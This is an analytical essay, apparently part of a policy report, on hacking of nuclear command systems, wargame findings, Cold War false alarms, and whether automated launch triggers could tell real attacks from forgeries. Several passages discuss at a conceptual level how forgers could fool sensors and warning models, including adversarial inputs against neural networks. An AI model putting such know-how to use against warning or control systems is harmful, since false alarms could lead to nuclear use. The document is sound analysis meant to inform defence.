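Acton thinks fear of being detected and hacked in return could enforce an agreement not to hack nuclear command systems, even though compliance would be hard to verify. The first scenario gives that idea some support. The agreement would matter most in a crisis like the second scenario, with an invasion under way and the other side considering a nuclear strike, but there mutual vulnerability restrained almost nobody.

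### Overconfidence in the exploit

The teams that could hack Other State were bolder in several ways. Schneider and colleagues found 43 written plans for the second scenario that explicitly discussed counterforce. Of these, 20 relied on the cyber exploit, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes on nuclear weapons, and four did not use it. One player proposed using the exploit to remove Other State's second strike and then attacking with nuclear weapons, but the rest of the team refused.

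Many players considered the exploit less escalatory than a conventional attack because it was covert. An exploit is also hard to use as a bargaining threat, since an enemy who learns about it can fix the flaw, so it is tempting to use early. The players probably underestimated how Other State would feel on discovering that it could no longer launch. Some teams that decided against a cyberattack worried about nuclear retaliation, and one chose to leave Other State's command system working to avoid unintended effects.

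The players also trusted their own exploit more than its description justified. Although the two handouts used the same cautious wording, players tended to assume that their exploit would work and that they could repair their vulnerability. Some planned to patch it even though they had learned that it was unclear how to do so. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their second plan, and many of those teams made it the central element.

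On this evidence, a leader who has hacked his opponent's command systems is more dangerous than the leader who has been hacked. The hacker may believe he has a short time to destroy his opponent's weapons while they cannot be fired at him. The hacked leader has more reason to be cautious, at least until the bombing starts.

### The teams that wanted a dead hand

Some teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by making it less dependent on the vulnerable command system. The researchers write that "many" turned to predelegation or even automation, which they consider a more insidious danger than a first strike. One team with only a vulnerability planned to emphasise "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces, so that Other State would expect retaliation even if its cyberattack worked. Another wrote that it would disable its command system to bring it to an "autonomous level".

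In the first scenario, a team with both an exploit and a vulnerability came up with the plan closest to a cyber trigger. The team would let lower-level commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and it planned to tell Other State this. This is predelegation, because the commanders would still have decided whether to retaliate. No plan quoted in the paper has an algorithm launch nuclear weapons in response to a cyberattack alone.

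Other plans are harder to classify. One team wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including the submarines, had authority to launch by itself if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. That could mean independent crews or independent machines, and the team, writing a few hurried lines during a game, did not specify which. This series also produced the requests to hand command to algorithms that Reader Supported News described in an article first published in the Atlantic. Schneider said they occurred in "many games", but the players usually did not explain how the system would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended.

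Neither source gives the number of players who chose predelegation or automation. The list of 16 actions included nuclear alert and nuclear attack but neither of these, so players who wanted them had to write them in, and some who would have ticked a box may not have mentioned them. The paper also does not compare how often each of the four groups chose automation, which makes it hard to tell how much the vulnerability contributed. Several of the quoted plans do come from vulnerable teams, and one player wrote that the vulnerability had "incentivized devolution and autonomy of nuclear command". The same player also wanted to replace digital equipment with analogue.

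A real government could not install an automatic launch system during a crisis, so the players' impulse is more worrying as a sign of what frightened officials might order in advance. Schneider told the Atlantic that she feared leaders would use AI to reduce their uncertainty without understanding how uncertain the algorithms are.

### What the game could not test

Each team made only one move per scenario and never saw a reply, and its choices in the first scenario did not affect the second. This let the researchers compare teams directly, and many players wrote conditional plans that looked several moves ahead. But escalation usually develops through actions and reactions. A vulnerable team that held back at first might have behaved differently once air strikes began to destroy its missiles.

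The researchers deliberately made the cyber threat extreme. They admit that one exploit could probably disable a state's nuclear launches only if its command system were highly centralised and had very few backups. They reasoned that if this threat had little effect on players, a weaker one would have even less. The extreme scenario strengthens the finding that vulnerability does not cause a rush to fire, but it weakens the finding about exploits, because a real leader would probably have a less powerful exploit and more advisers warning that it might fail.

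The players were a more mixed group than the former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers described in the Atlantic article. They included a former head of state, and 56% called themselves senior professionals, but 18% were students or in entry-level jobs and only 16% claimed nuclear expertise. About 71% were American, so leaders of other nuclear powers may see the same threat differently. Leaders of weaker states may too, since the game made the two countries equally strong. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) notes the argument that North Korea would need little prompting to use nuclear weapons first if it feared losing control of them.

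A larger gap between the game and Acton's theory is that no attack had happened in the game. The vulnerable teams had only learned from an intelligence report that Other State could attack their command system. They did not have to interpret a program whose purpose was unclear, decide whether a failed link was sabotage or work out which country was responsible, and they received no spoofed alerts. Mostly, people did not fire just because they might soon lose the ability to do so, but the game did not test whether they would mistake spying for an attack.

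### The record outside nuclear command

Cyber operations against targets other than command systems have rarely made crises more violent. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* summarises research using large sets of cases, studies of hacking during conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments. None of this research linked cyber operations to more violent crises, and in some cases the operations seemed to calm a crisis.

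Scholars have offered several reasons why a cyberattack may not push leaders to escalate. The physical damage is often small or temporary, as it was with Stuxnet. Exploits are difficult to create and maintain, which makes them poor tools for coercion. People seem to react less emotionally to a hack than to more visible uses of force. Governments also share civilian networks with their rivals to some extent, which gives them a reason to be careful. A hack may also give a leader an alternative to bombing.

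Some of these explanations apply poorly to nuclear command. A temporary loss of service is an inconvenience at a bank, but a half-hour outage that stopped a country from retaliating could decide a war. The public's mild reaction to stolen files is also little guide to how a president would react on learning that he cannot reach his submarines. Schneider and colleagues note that there is no large collection of cases involving nuclear command systems. The record still makes it less likely that leaders will treat every intrusion as an act of war, and it puts the burden of proof on those who expect nuclear command to be an exception.

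### Why the shape of the network matters

In a 2026 article, Schneider tries to reconcile the frightening theories with the reassuring record by arguing that the effect of a cyberattack depends on the structure of the network it hits. A network consists of nodes, such as satellites or command posts, and the links between them. If a few large hubs handle most of the traffic, losing one can bring down the whole system. If many small nodes connect by many routes, as on the internet, the network can lose a large number of them and still work. Governments still like centralised networks because they are efficient and easier to control.

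In her analysis, deliberate nuclear escalation is most likely when a state has a few large hubs that serve only nuclear forces. An attacker then knows what he is hitting and can be fairly confident that the attack will cripple the system, which may persuade him to strike first. If conventional forces share those hubs, inadvertent escalation becomes the main danger, because an enemy may attack them to win a conventional battle. With many small, shared nodes, no single loss matters much, but the complexity raises the risk of accidental use. A dense network reserved for nuclear forces is the safest against cyberattack, but it is also the most expensive and the least efficient.

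A real command system combines several of these designs. The old American warning network relied on a few satellites, whereas the modern one collects data from many sensors. Hacking one sensor should achieve little, because the others would expose the error. But the data flow into a few processing centres, which also serve conventional forces and are much better targets. Few command posts can order a launch, because no government wants many people to have that power. Schneider thinks these posts are extremely hard to hack and that a successful hack would be extremely dangerous.

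Schneider thinks the most dangerous attacks overall are those that undermine trust in data, because they are more feasible than destroying a major hub. An intruder changes some of the information in a processing centre. The operators do not fully understand the algorithms that sort it, so after finding a few errors they may stop believing anything the system reports. If fear of hackers has already led the state to put its weapons on alert and give launch authority to officers in the field, one of them may have to interpret a garbled warning with very little time and no reliable way to check it. Schneider calls the likely result accidental use, but inadvertent escalation would often be the better term, because an officer who fires after believing a false report has still decided to fire.

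This part of Schneider's argument is theoretical, and it is in some tension with her own wargame, where doubt led to restraint. The two can be reconciled because the players doubted whether their weapons would work, while the officer in her argument doubts whether an attack is coming. But she also acknowledges that people have so far been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially those caused by cyber vulnerabilities. Distrust of data may therefore be dangerous mainly after a state has raised its alert level and loosened its control. The wargame gives some reason to worry about that, since four in five teams went on nuclear alert in the second scenario.

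The two studies agree that adding nodes and more routes between them would help. Attackers would be less sure that their exploits would work, and in the game, that confidence appeared to be the main source of danger. An automatic launch system could have the opposite effect if it sent everything through one program, because that program would become a new hub.

### Evidence that would settle the question

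Schneider and colleagues have published replication files for their game, which may contain some of the missing evidence. If the files include the full written plans, another researcher could count how many teams in each of the four groups chose predelegation, how many clearly meant a machine, and how many used wording that leaves it open. If automation were just as common among teams without a vulnerability, the claim that fear of hacking encourages it would look much weaker.

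A new game could test Acton's theory more directly. Some teams would find a program they knew was only for spying, others would find one they knew was for sabotage, and the rest would find one whose purpose they didn't know. If the teams in doubt behaved like those facing sabotage, that would support his main fear. The game would need several moves and a live opponent. Teams should be able to choose automated retaliation, and they should get an honest estimate of how often it would fire by mistake. The game should also vary the exploit's chance of success, to find out whether a 50% chance makes teams as bold as a high one. The results would be more convincing if the players had experience of nuclear command and came from more than one nuclear power.

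Historical records would be better evidence than any game. Acton's fears would become less plausible if governments that found foreign malware in their nuclear networks had quietly removed it, and more plausible if they had raised alert levels or handed launch authority to field commanders, even without firing a weapon. Such records are probably highly classified. The most useful ones would cover intrusions that officials discovered during a crisis, because a calm response in peacetime is weak evidence of what the same officials would do with nuclear forces already on alert.

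## Can a machine tell a real attack from a forged one?

Even leaders who react calmly to a suspected hack have to find out whether the warning on their screens is true. The closest public evidence on how well people and machines do this comes from the Cold War, when American and Soviet warning systems several times reported attacks that were not happening. Faults and mistakes caused those false alarms. A forged warning should be harder to recognise, because somebody will have designed it to look convincing.

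### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack, written to test the computers, somehow entered the live warning display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning headquarters in Colorado. NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise it as false. Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House note. Officers at two other command posts, which had their own lines to some of the sensors, noticed anomalies within a minute. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. Officials dismissed the attack as false in less than six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's flying command post still took off in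 response to the alarm, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

The false alarms of June 1980 started in a computer that put NORAD's findings into messages for other command posts. It sent a message continuously to show that the lines worked. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip that cost less than fifty cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared and then showed 2,020 ICBMs. Some minutes later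 the Pentagon's command centre also showed false missiles, including 220 that had supposedly already landed.

The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found that officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

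The alert nevertheless lasted about half an hour. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructs the night from declassified documents. NORAD seems to have reported at 2:28 and again at 2:40 that it saw no attack. The Pentagon duty officer still called a higher-level conference at 2:49, which caused a command aircraft in the Pacific to take off, and the conference ended only at 2:57. Hart and Goldwater write that he called it to close the incident, an explanation Podvig finds far too generous. In Podvig's view, the officers deferred to their checklists, none of which covered a display that nobody trusted.

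The false warnings came back on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same arrangement as before to find the fault. Engineers had installed an automatic check to block false messages, but it failed to stop this one, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD dismissed the warning almost immediately, but Strategic Air Command again ordered its crews to start their engines and took 17 minutes to end the alert.

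On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that watched for American launches wrongly reported five missiles. The sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since the system began operating the year before. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) recounts that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation of the launches and then reported a false alarm.

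Petrov's report of a false alarm was an informed guess, made well before he could be sure. He later said his main reason was that the United States would have opened a war with a barrage, not five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. But the radars could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later, so at first this was weak evidence. Hackaday's *The False Alarm That Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* (2021) quotes him as saying that he realised only after 23 minutes that nothing had happened.

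Petrov is less likely to have prevented a nuclear war than many accounts suggest, given Podvig's description of Soviet procedure. If the leaders had believed the alarm, they could have issued a preliminary command that made a launch order possible, but the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before anyone gave that order. A machine that launched on the satellite's report would have done so without waiting for explosions.

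### What a written rule would have done

A trigger that required satellites and radars to report the same attack would have rejected all of these alarms. It would have had to read the sensors directly, because the false data in 1979 and 1980 appeared in the computers that processed and distributed the warnings. A program could also have made this check faster than the officers did on 3 June. Some of those officers were already following a rule, since Strategic Air Command's instructions required the duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of attack. New instructions later required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first.

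People wrote that better rule after the old one failed. The engineers who designed the line-check message meant to make the system more reliable, and apparently did not foresee that the message could itself produce warnings. Soviet programmers rewrote their software to filter out reflections from clouds only after the 1983 alarm, according to the AI Incident Database.

Petrov's reasoning would also make a poor rule. A program that ignored any attack with only a few missiles would have rejected the 1983 alarm, but it would have accepted as real the mass attack in the 1979 simulation and the 2,020 ICBMs reported in June 1980. It would also ignore a real attack that began with a few missiles fired to kill the leadership.

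Hart and Goldwater list another case that would be hard for any rule to handle. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during training, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States. The missiles were real, so every sensor that detected them was right, but even agreement between sensors cannot show whether anyone has started a war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that mistaken indications could occur again because no system could cover all exceptions.

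Hart and Goldwater thought the human part of the system had worked properly in June 1980, but the record probably makes people look more reliable than they are. It includes only false alarms after which nobody launched, because a mistaken launch would have been recorded as the start of a war. None of the warnings was of a real attack, so nobody knows whether the same officers would have recognised one. The record is also incomplete. Before June 1980 nobody logged the false messages caused by computer and communications failures, which NORAD guessed happened two or three times a year, and Podvig calls the Soviet record fragmentary.

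The American officers were also lucky in their timing. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or serious tension with Moscow, might have made officials jumpier and led them to launch bombers or do something worse. Someone forging an attack would have good reason to time it for such a moment.

### How often an alarm would be real

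Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even an accurate sensor could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real attack in a given period. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks, and in a period without an attack it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. If p is the chance of an attack, d the chance of detecting it and f the chance of a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

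P(attack, given an alarm) = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table applies this formula to one sensor, two independent sensors that must agree, and two sensors that a single compromise can fool. In the last case, the chance of such a compromise in any period is also 1 in 10,000.

| Step | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, d | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 | 0.9801 |
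| False alarm, f | 0.001 | 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 | 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101 |
| Attack and alarm, p × d | 0.0001 × 0.99 = 0.000099 | 0.0001 × 0.9801 ≈ 0.000098 | ≈ 0.000098 |
| No attack but an alarm, (1 − p) × f | 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001 | 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000001 | 0.9999 × 0.000101 ≈ 0.000101 |
| Chance that the alarm is real | about 9% | about 99% | about 49% |

In a million such periods, about 100 would contain an attack. A single sensor would detect 99 of those attacks but also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Two independent sensors would both detect 98 of the attacks and together raise only one false alarm. If one compromise can fool both sensors, there would also be about 100 forged alarms, leaving the leader or the machine with roughly even odds that an alarm is real.

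How realistic the figure of 1 in 1,000 is depends on what counts as an alarm. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since the first missile-warning radars started work in 1960. If the period is a day, that is close to the invented rate. But in 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, or about one every four days. Only four of those alarms went to a more senior conference. Three came from sensor or computer errors, and the fourth was the Soviet training launch. People therefore did most of the filtering when they looked at the data. The invented chance of attack is, if anything, too high for peacetime, since 1 in 10,000 a day would mean a nuclear attack every 27 years on average.

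In a crisis, an attack is more likely, so an alarm is more believable. If the chance of attack rose to 1 in 100, an alarm from the single sensor would be real about 91% of the time. Supporters of automation could reasonably say that this is when they would switch the system on. But the chance of a forgery might rise too, because an enemy or a third party would have more reason to attempt one. If that chance also reached 1 in 100, an alarm from the two sensors with a shared weakness would again be real only about half the time. With good sensors, whether an alarm is likely to be real depends almost entirely on how likely an attack is compared with a successful forgery, and nobody can measure either probability.

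### When the safeguards fail together

The drop from 99% to 49% is due to common-mode failure, in which a single compromise fools both sensors. If the same compromise could also fool a third sensor, adding one would leave the chance that the alarm was real at about 49%. Engineers have to identify what the sensors share, such as software, a supplier, a communications link or a computer that combines their data.

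In June 1980, one small computer sent false missile counts to several command posts. An observer who treated each post's warning as independent evidence would have thought that several sources confirmed an attack, when all the posts were reading messages from the same faulty machine. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and never showed the false missiles, and at the time NORAD could not see what it was sending to the others. The random twos revealed the fault because they produced different numbers in different places. An intruder in that computer could have avoided this inconsistency by sending every post the same plausible false data.

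A rule that requires agreement also makes a real attack easier to miss. In the example, one sensor misses 1% of attacks, and the pair misses about 2%. An enemy who could jam either sensor could keep the system from launching at all, because the two sensors would never agree. Designers can let the system launch on one sensor if the other goes silent, but then a forger can trigger a launch by silencing one sensor and fooling only the other.

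### What machine learning changes

Machine learning could recognise patterns that nobody has written a rule for. Developers can use recorded launches to train a model to recognise a rocket engine, but there are almost no real nuclear attacks to train it on, so they have to simulate the start of a war.

Training on simulated cases can distort the confidence score that a model attaches to its answer. Suppose developers train a model on simulations in which half the cases are attacks. Alarms from the single sensor in the table would be right 99.9% of the time in those simulations, but only 9% of the time in the example, where the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000. A model trained this way might display the higher figure on a president's screen. Engineers could correct for the difference if they knew how common attacks really are, but they do not. Nobody can check a nuclear warning model's confidence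 against outcomes the way weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance.

A model can also fail in conditions missing from its training data. One trained on the first year of Soviet satellite data might have had no examples of sunlight striking the clouds at the angle of September 1983, and might have labelled the flashes as missiles because no other category fitted better. Developers could add the reflections to the training data afterwards, much as the Soviet programmers changed their software. This works fairly well for natural events because they recur, but a forger can keep looking for false signals that the training data doesn't cover.

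The forger can also exploit the model's weaknesses with the specially crafted inputs that Avin and Amadae describe. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that such inputs can make a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, give a wrong answer with high confidence, and they judged these tools too immature to work without human control in nuclear operations. Six years later, participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop still thought that little was known about how models would fail, and that the risk of an enemy corrupting their data was high. They considered AI most useful where the stakes are low, real data are available and people can oversee the results. A launch trigger would meet none of these conditions, though the participants' views are judgements from a one-day unclassified workshop, not measurements of any warning system.

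Machine learning might also remove the means by which officers caught the earlier errors. In June 1980 they could see that the missile count had jumped from 200 to 2,020 for no reason, and they could telephone NORAD. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might not have settled anything, because its staff might not have known how the system reached its conclusion. Automation bias would make the officers even less likely to object.

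### Why a good forgery is hard

Forging an attack is also very difficult, because real missiles appear to different sensors in a certain order. Hart and Goldwater described this sequence for a Soviet attack in 1980. Satellites would detect both submarine-launched missiles and ICBMs shortly after launch. Coastal radars would detect the submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the radars that watched for ICBMs would pick those up several minutes later. Another radar would track the ICBMs near the end of their flight. A convincing forgery would have to put the same missiles into all of these records, at the right times and on matching paths, for as long as half an hour.

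A forger would also have to reach data that arrive by separate routes. In 1980 the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their readings straight to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. The simulated attack of 1979 was a good, if accidental, test of this arrangement. It was realistic enough to worry NORAD's staff, but officers elsewhere found the first inconsistencies within a minute because the simulation had not affected the sensors. This is the best historical evidence that varied sensors can expose even a realistic false attack. The modern American network may not do as well, because its data flow into a few processing centres, which Schneider considers much better targets than any single sensor.

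Software may also find tampering that people miss. After the June alarms, NORAD's engineers added programs that traced each warning message through its preparation to confirm that what went out matched what had come in. They also added a few extra digits calculated from each message, which the receiving computer can recalculate to detect a change. In a fraction of a second, such a program can find an error that kept officers busy for half an hour. Machine learning might go further and detect, for example, that the background noise in a radar signal repeats too exactly. The 2025 workshop listed verifying signals and identities among the possible benefits of AI.

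None of these checks can prove that an attack is real. An intruder who can rewrite a message can usually recalculate simple check digits too. A digital signature, which requires a secret key, is much harder to fake, but a valid one proves only that a message came from a particular machine and that nobody altered it on the way. If the intruder has corrupted the sensor's own data, the machine will sign a false report.

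An enemy could exploit the checks by adding obvious errors to a real attack. A stricter filter makes this easier, because the attacker only has to make his missiles look like a malfunction. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled the June alarms so well could have coped with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. Brown had a similar worry, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one.

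Better intrusion-detection software would help a person who can wait before deciding whether to retaliate. But if a detected intrusion triggered retaliation automatically, the same software would also pick up more harmless spying, which could start a war.

### What testing could show

Engineers could test a warning program fairly thoroughly against known problems. They could replay every recorded false alarm, disconnect sensors, corrupt messages and pay skilled hackers to invent attacks. They could also give the same data to experienced crews and compare the errors, which would be a fairer test than comparing the program with a perfect human. Years of ordinary operation would show how often it mistook clouds, satellites and training launches for an attack. Good results would be a strong reason to let it advise people.

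The tests would have to run on separate equipment. The simulated attack of 1979 was part of a test, and Brown told Carter that new restrictions on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data was twice mistaken for real data, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real, and on 6 March somebody at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The staff recognised both errors quickly, the second partly because everyone involved had advance notice. NORAD later spent $16 million on a separate test centre.

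A copy of a system may not fail the way the original does. By 1981, NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, according to GAO. The commander of NORAD acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure of November 1979, and after the June alarms engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from September 1985, reported that false events had continued after repairs.

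Very rare failures are almost impossible to measure. To be 95% confident that a system produces a false alarm on fewer than 1 in 10,000 days, engineers would have to watch it run for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. According to Podvig, Soviet designers set a still stricter standard for unauthorised launches, which they wanted to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No trial could confirm a probability that low, so engineers would have to calculate it from the reliability of the parts and assume that the parts fail independently.

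Engineers can simulate millions of days quickly, but only with the conditions and forgeries they have thought of. Decades without a successful forgery would not prove the system reliable either, because forgeries do not occur at a steady rate, as chip failures may. An intruder who has found a flaw can wait through years of tests and exploit it on the one day when the state has switched its automatic system on.

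## Does an automated threat deter?

A state might accept some risk of a mistaken launch if its automatic system prevented enough deliberate attacks. Threats of nuclear retaliation are often hard to believe, because a leader who answers a limited attack with nuclear weapons invites a nuclear reply that could destroy his own country. The enemy may therefore expect him to back down. Automation is supposed to make the threat believable by taking that choice away from him.

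### Burning the bridge

The idea behind an automated threat is the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he noticed this as a graduate student, while reading reviews of a book on game theory.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explained why an army might burn the bridge behind it. An enemy who expects the soldiers to run may keep advancing. Once the bridge is gone, the soldiers have to fight if he attacks, so only the enemy can still avoid a battle. Schelling saw the same principle in the tactics of the Greek commander Xenophon, who placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine and wanted the enemy to have an easy retreat in every direction.

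Schelling thought that a government which could bind itself to a catastrophic response would not be crazy to do so, since it would never have to carry the response out. But he said this requires an enemy who understands exactly what will happen if he breaks the rule and who is in control of his own side. Schelling also doubted that the United States could make such a commitment believable just by announcing it, because the Soviets would expect it to reconsider and give them what his children called "one more chance".

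A threat can deter even if the disaster it threatens is not certain. In *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, Schelling (1980) imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with a known probability of starting a total war, and nobody can stop it until the enemy meets certain demands. Few people would believe a leader who promised to start that war himself, but they might believe that he had switched on a box with a 1% chance of starting it. Schelling added that such a box may be less risky the more automatic it is, because the enemy gains nothing by holding out to test the leader's nerve.

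Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, apply this reasoning to computers. A state can make its nuclear threats more frightening by putting missiles on high alert or giving launch authority to junior officers, but somebody still has to choose to fire. A program carries out a suicidal threat unless its designers have made it take the consequences into account. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the effect to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

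Automating retaliation is like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, which only works if the other driver sees it happen. People also have to design an automatic launch system, switch it on and, if it has an override, refrain from using it. An enemy might doubt that they would do any of this.

### The Estonia experiments

No state has openly used an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested such threats with surveys in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

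In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other he announces that artificial intelligence will launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his order, and in the automated version the system is on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said how strongly they would support crossing it.

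The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the first survey of the public, in September 2023, the automated version said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin from the later surveys because a real system might include an override. Members of the public each read one of the two versions, but each MP read both, in random order, because there were so few MPs.

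| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Slightly lower, but not significantly | About 9 percentage points lower |
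| Estimated chance of an accidental Russian launch | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

The figure of 12.3 points is the difference between the average probabilities that the two groups gave, not the share of people who changed their minds. In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz put the public effect at "over 13" points, perhaps because they meant the larger survey. They call the changes "meaningful but modest". Between 42% and 47% of the 2023 respondents still supported crossing the line.

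The MPs' answers are the most relevant to government policy and the most puzzling. The MPs were less willing to defy an automated threat, yet they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. Neither explanation was tested. The result is also fragile, because a nine-point difference among 117 MPs is a net shift of only about ten. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

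A leader may get much of the benefit without automating anything. An earlier draft of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), reports that 35% of the public thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat. Among MPs, how much automation added depends on the measure. An explicit threat under Putin's own control raised their opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automation added only 0.18. But the share of MPs who would support crossing the line fell by 13 percentage points, and automation accounts for about nine of those.

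Putin's threat in the scenario is also harder to make work than a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack. He is trying to keep land he has just seized, and many scholars think nuclear threats are of little use except in self-defence. The automated threat still had some effect, which gives some support to Schelling's theory. But the scenario tests coercion, with NATO's military intervention as the trigger, and involves no hacking. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might also make the threat of a nuclear response to a major cyberattack more credible, but they leave that for future research.

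### From air strikes to malware

A government that sends aircraft to bomb Russian troops knows that it is crossing Putin's line and that Russia will see who did it. But a hacker may have good reason to expect to stay anonymous. An automatic system that cannot identify him must either not launch or launch at an enemy chosen in advance. A third party has little to fear from either response.

An intruder's anonymity may matter less in a crisis. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a working paper on hacking and nuclear deterrence, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) expect the circumstances to leave few plausible suspects. An intruder who wants a concession also has to say what he wants, which narrows the list further. But an intruder who is only copying files or preparing for a possible war has no reason to reveal anything.

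Drawing a clear line around a network is also much harder. Putin's line in the experiment was easy to understand because NATO only had to keep its missiles and strike aircraft away from his forces. A state with a cyber trigger would have to specify which computers it was protecting and what an intruder must not do to them. Enemies would learn from a precise list which computers mattered most, but if the warning were vague, a rival might cross the line by hacking what it took to be an ordinary military network.

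A rival may already have broken the rule when it is announced. If the rival has malware inside the command system, leaving it there is dangerous, but removing it is also dangerous because the defenders may notice the activity. The rival therefore lacks the easy retreat that Xenophon wanted his enemies to have.

Schelling's other condition, that the enemy must control his own side, is just as hard to meet. Malware can spread further than its makers intended, and a government may not know everything its hackers are doing. Schelling thought that if one might misjudge how well an enemy controls his agents, threatening a moderate risk of war might be better than threatening certain war, since it could still deter the actions the enemy does control. A human leader who might or might not retaliate already poses such a risk, while a machine that always fires would retaliate even for an attack the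 enemy did not intend.

A state could reduce that danger by setting the threshold very high, so that the machine would respond only to an attack that crippled the command system. That threat might work fairly well against a rival who expected the state to trace the attack. Gartzke and Lindsay similarly think that American warnings of a military response to hacking may limit how destructive cyberattacks become but have no credibility against everyday intrusions. The automated threat would not deter the long reconnaissance that precedes a crippling attack, or a rival who expected to disable the machine first.

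### An advantage nobody can reveal

Most of Gartzke and Lindsay's paper concerns what happens when a state secretly gains that ability. They begin by contrasting nuclear and cyber weapons. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because knowing about a missile barely helps anyone stop it, whereas a hacking tool usually stops working once the victim knows about it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery.

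A state that has hacked its rival's nuclear command system faces what Gartzke and Lindsay call the cyber commitment problem. If it reveals the hack to win a concession, the rival can repair the damage and the advantage disappears. If it says nothing, the rival still believes its deterrent works and may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Gartzke and Lindsay consider the rival's ignorance more dangerous than the panic other scholars fear, because a leader who discovers his weapons may not work has a reason to compromise.

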